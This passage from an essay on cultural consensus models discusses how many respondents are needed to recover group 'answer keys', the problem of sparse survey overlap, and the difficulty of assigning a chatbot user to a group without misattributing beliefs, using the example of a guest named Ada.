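The models with keys assume that once we know a person's group, one departure from its key tells us nothing about the next. If Ada wouldn't bring a present to a friend's birthday, the models don't raise the probability that she would skip one at a friend's wedding. They also recover a group's conclusions without the reasons for them. A key can record that a group brings presents to friends' parties, but a logic solver needs the rule that leads to that conclusion. Researchers have to infer the rule themselves, as Mueller and Veinott did when they compared remedies with contagion.

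If everyone shares one answer key, a few people are enough to recover it. Romney and colleagues calculate that if people know 70% of the answers on average, nine of them are enough to determine the answers to at least 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence. Finding several keys takes more people, because a sample of 23 would include only about two members of a group that makes up a tenth of the population.

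The respondents also have to answer the same questions. In Whiting and Watts's survey, each person rated 50 of 4,407 claims at random, so two people had on average only

$$\frac{50 \times 50}{4407} \approx 0.6$$

claims in common, and most pairs have no match rate at all. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) points out that counting factors works only if few answers are missing, and estimates the number of groups in another way, as Gürkan and Suchow do. A simpler precaution is to ask everyone the same core set of questions.

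To use the groups, a chatbot would also have to work out which one a user belongs to. Guessing from age or nationality may not work, because Gürkan and Suchow found that demographic details did not clearly explain the groups in the leadership data. They also warn that people belong to several cultures at once and may follow different norms in different settings, which a model with one group per person can't represent.

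Even someone assigned to the right group may not share all of its beliefs. In the table of guests, two of the five would bring a present to a friend's birthday. If we replace each guest's answer with their group's, the number rises to three, because Ada belongs to a group that brings presents to friends. The abductive probability that a present is required rises from 40% to 60%, and the verdict changes from "false" to "true". If Ada misread the question, 60% is the better figure. But if she and her friends have agreed to stop giving each other birthday presents, we would be attributing to her a belief she has rejected. We can't tell which is the case from her answers to the six questions, so someone would have to ask her.
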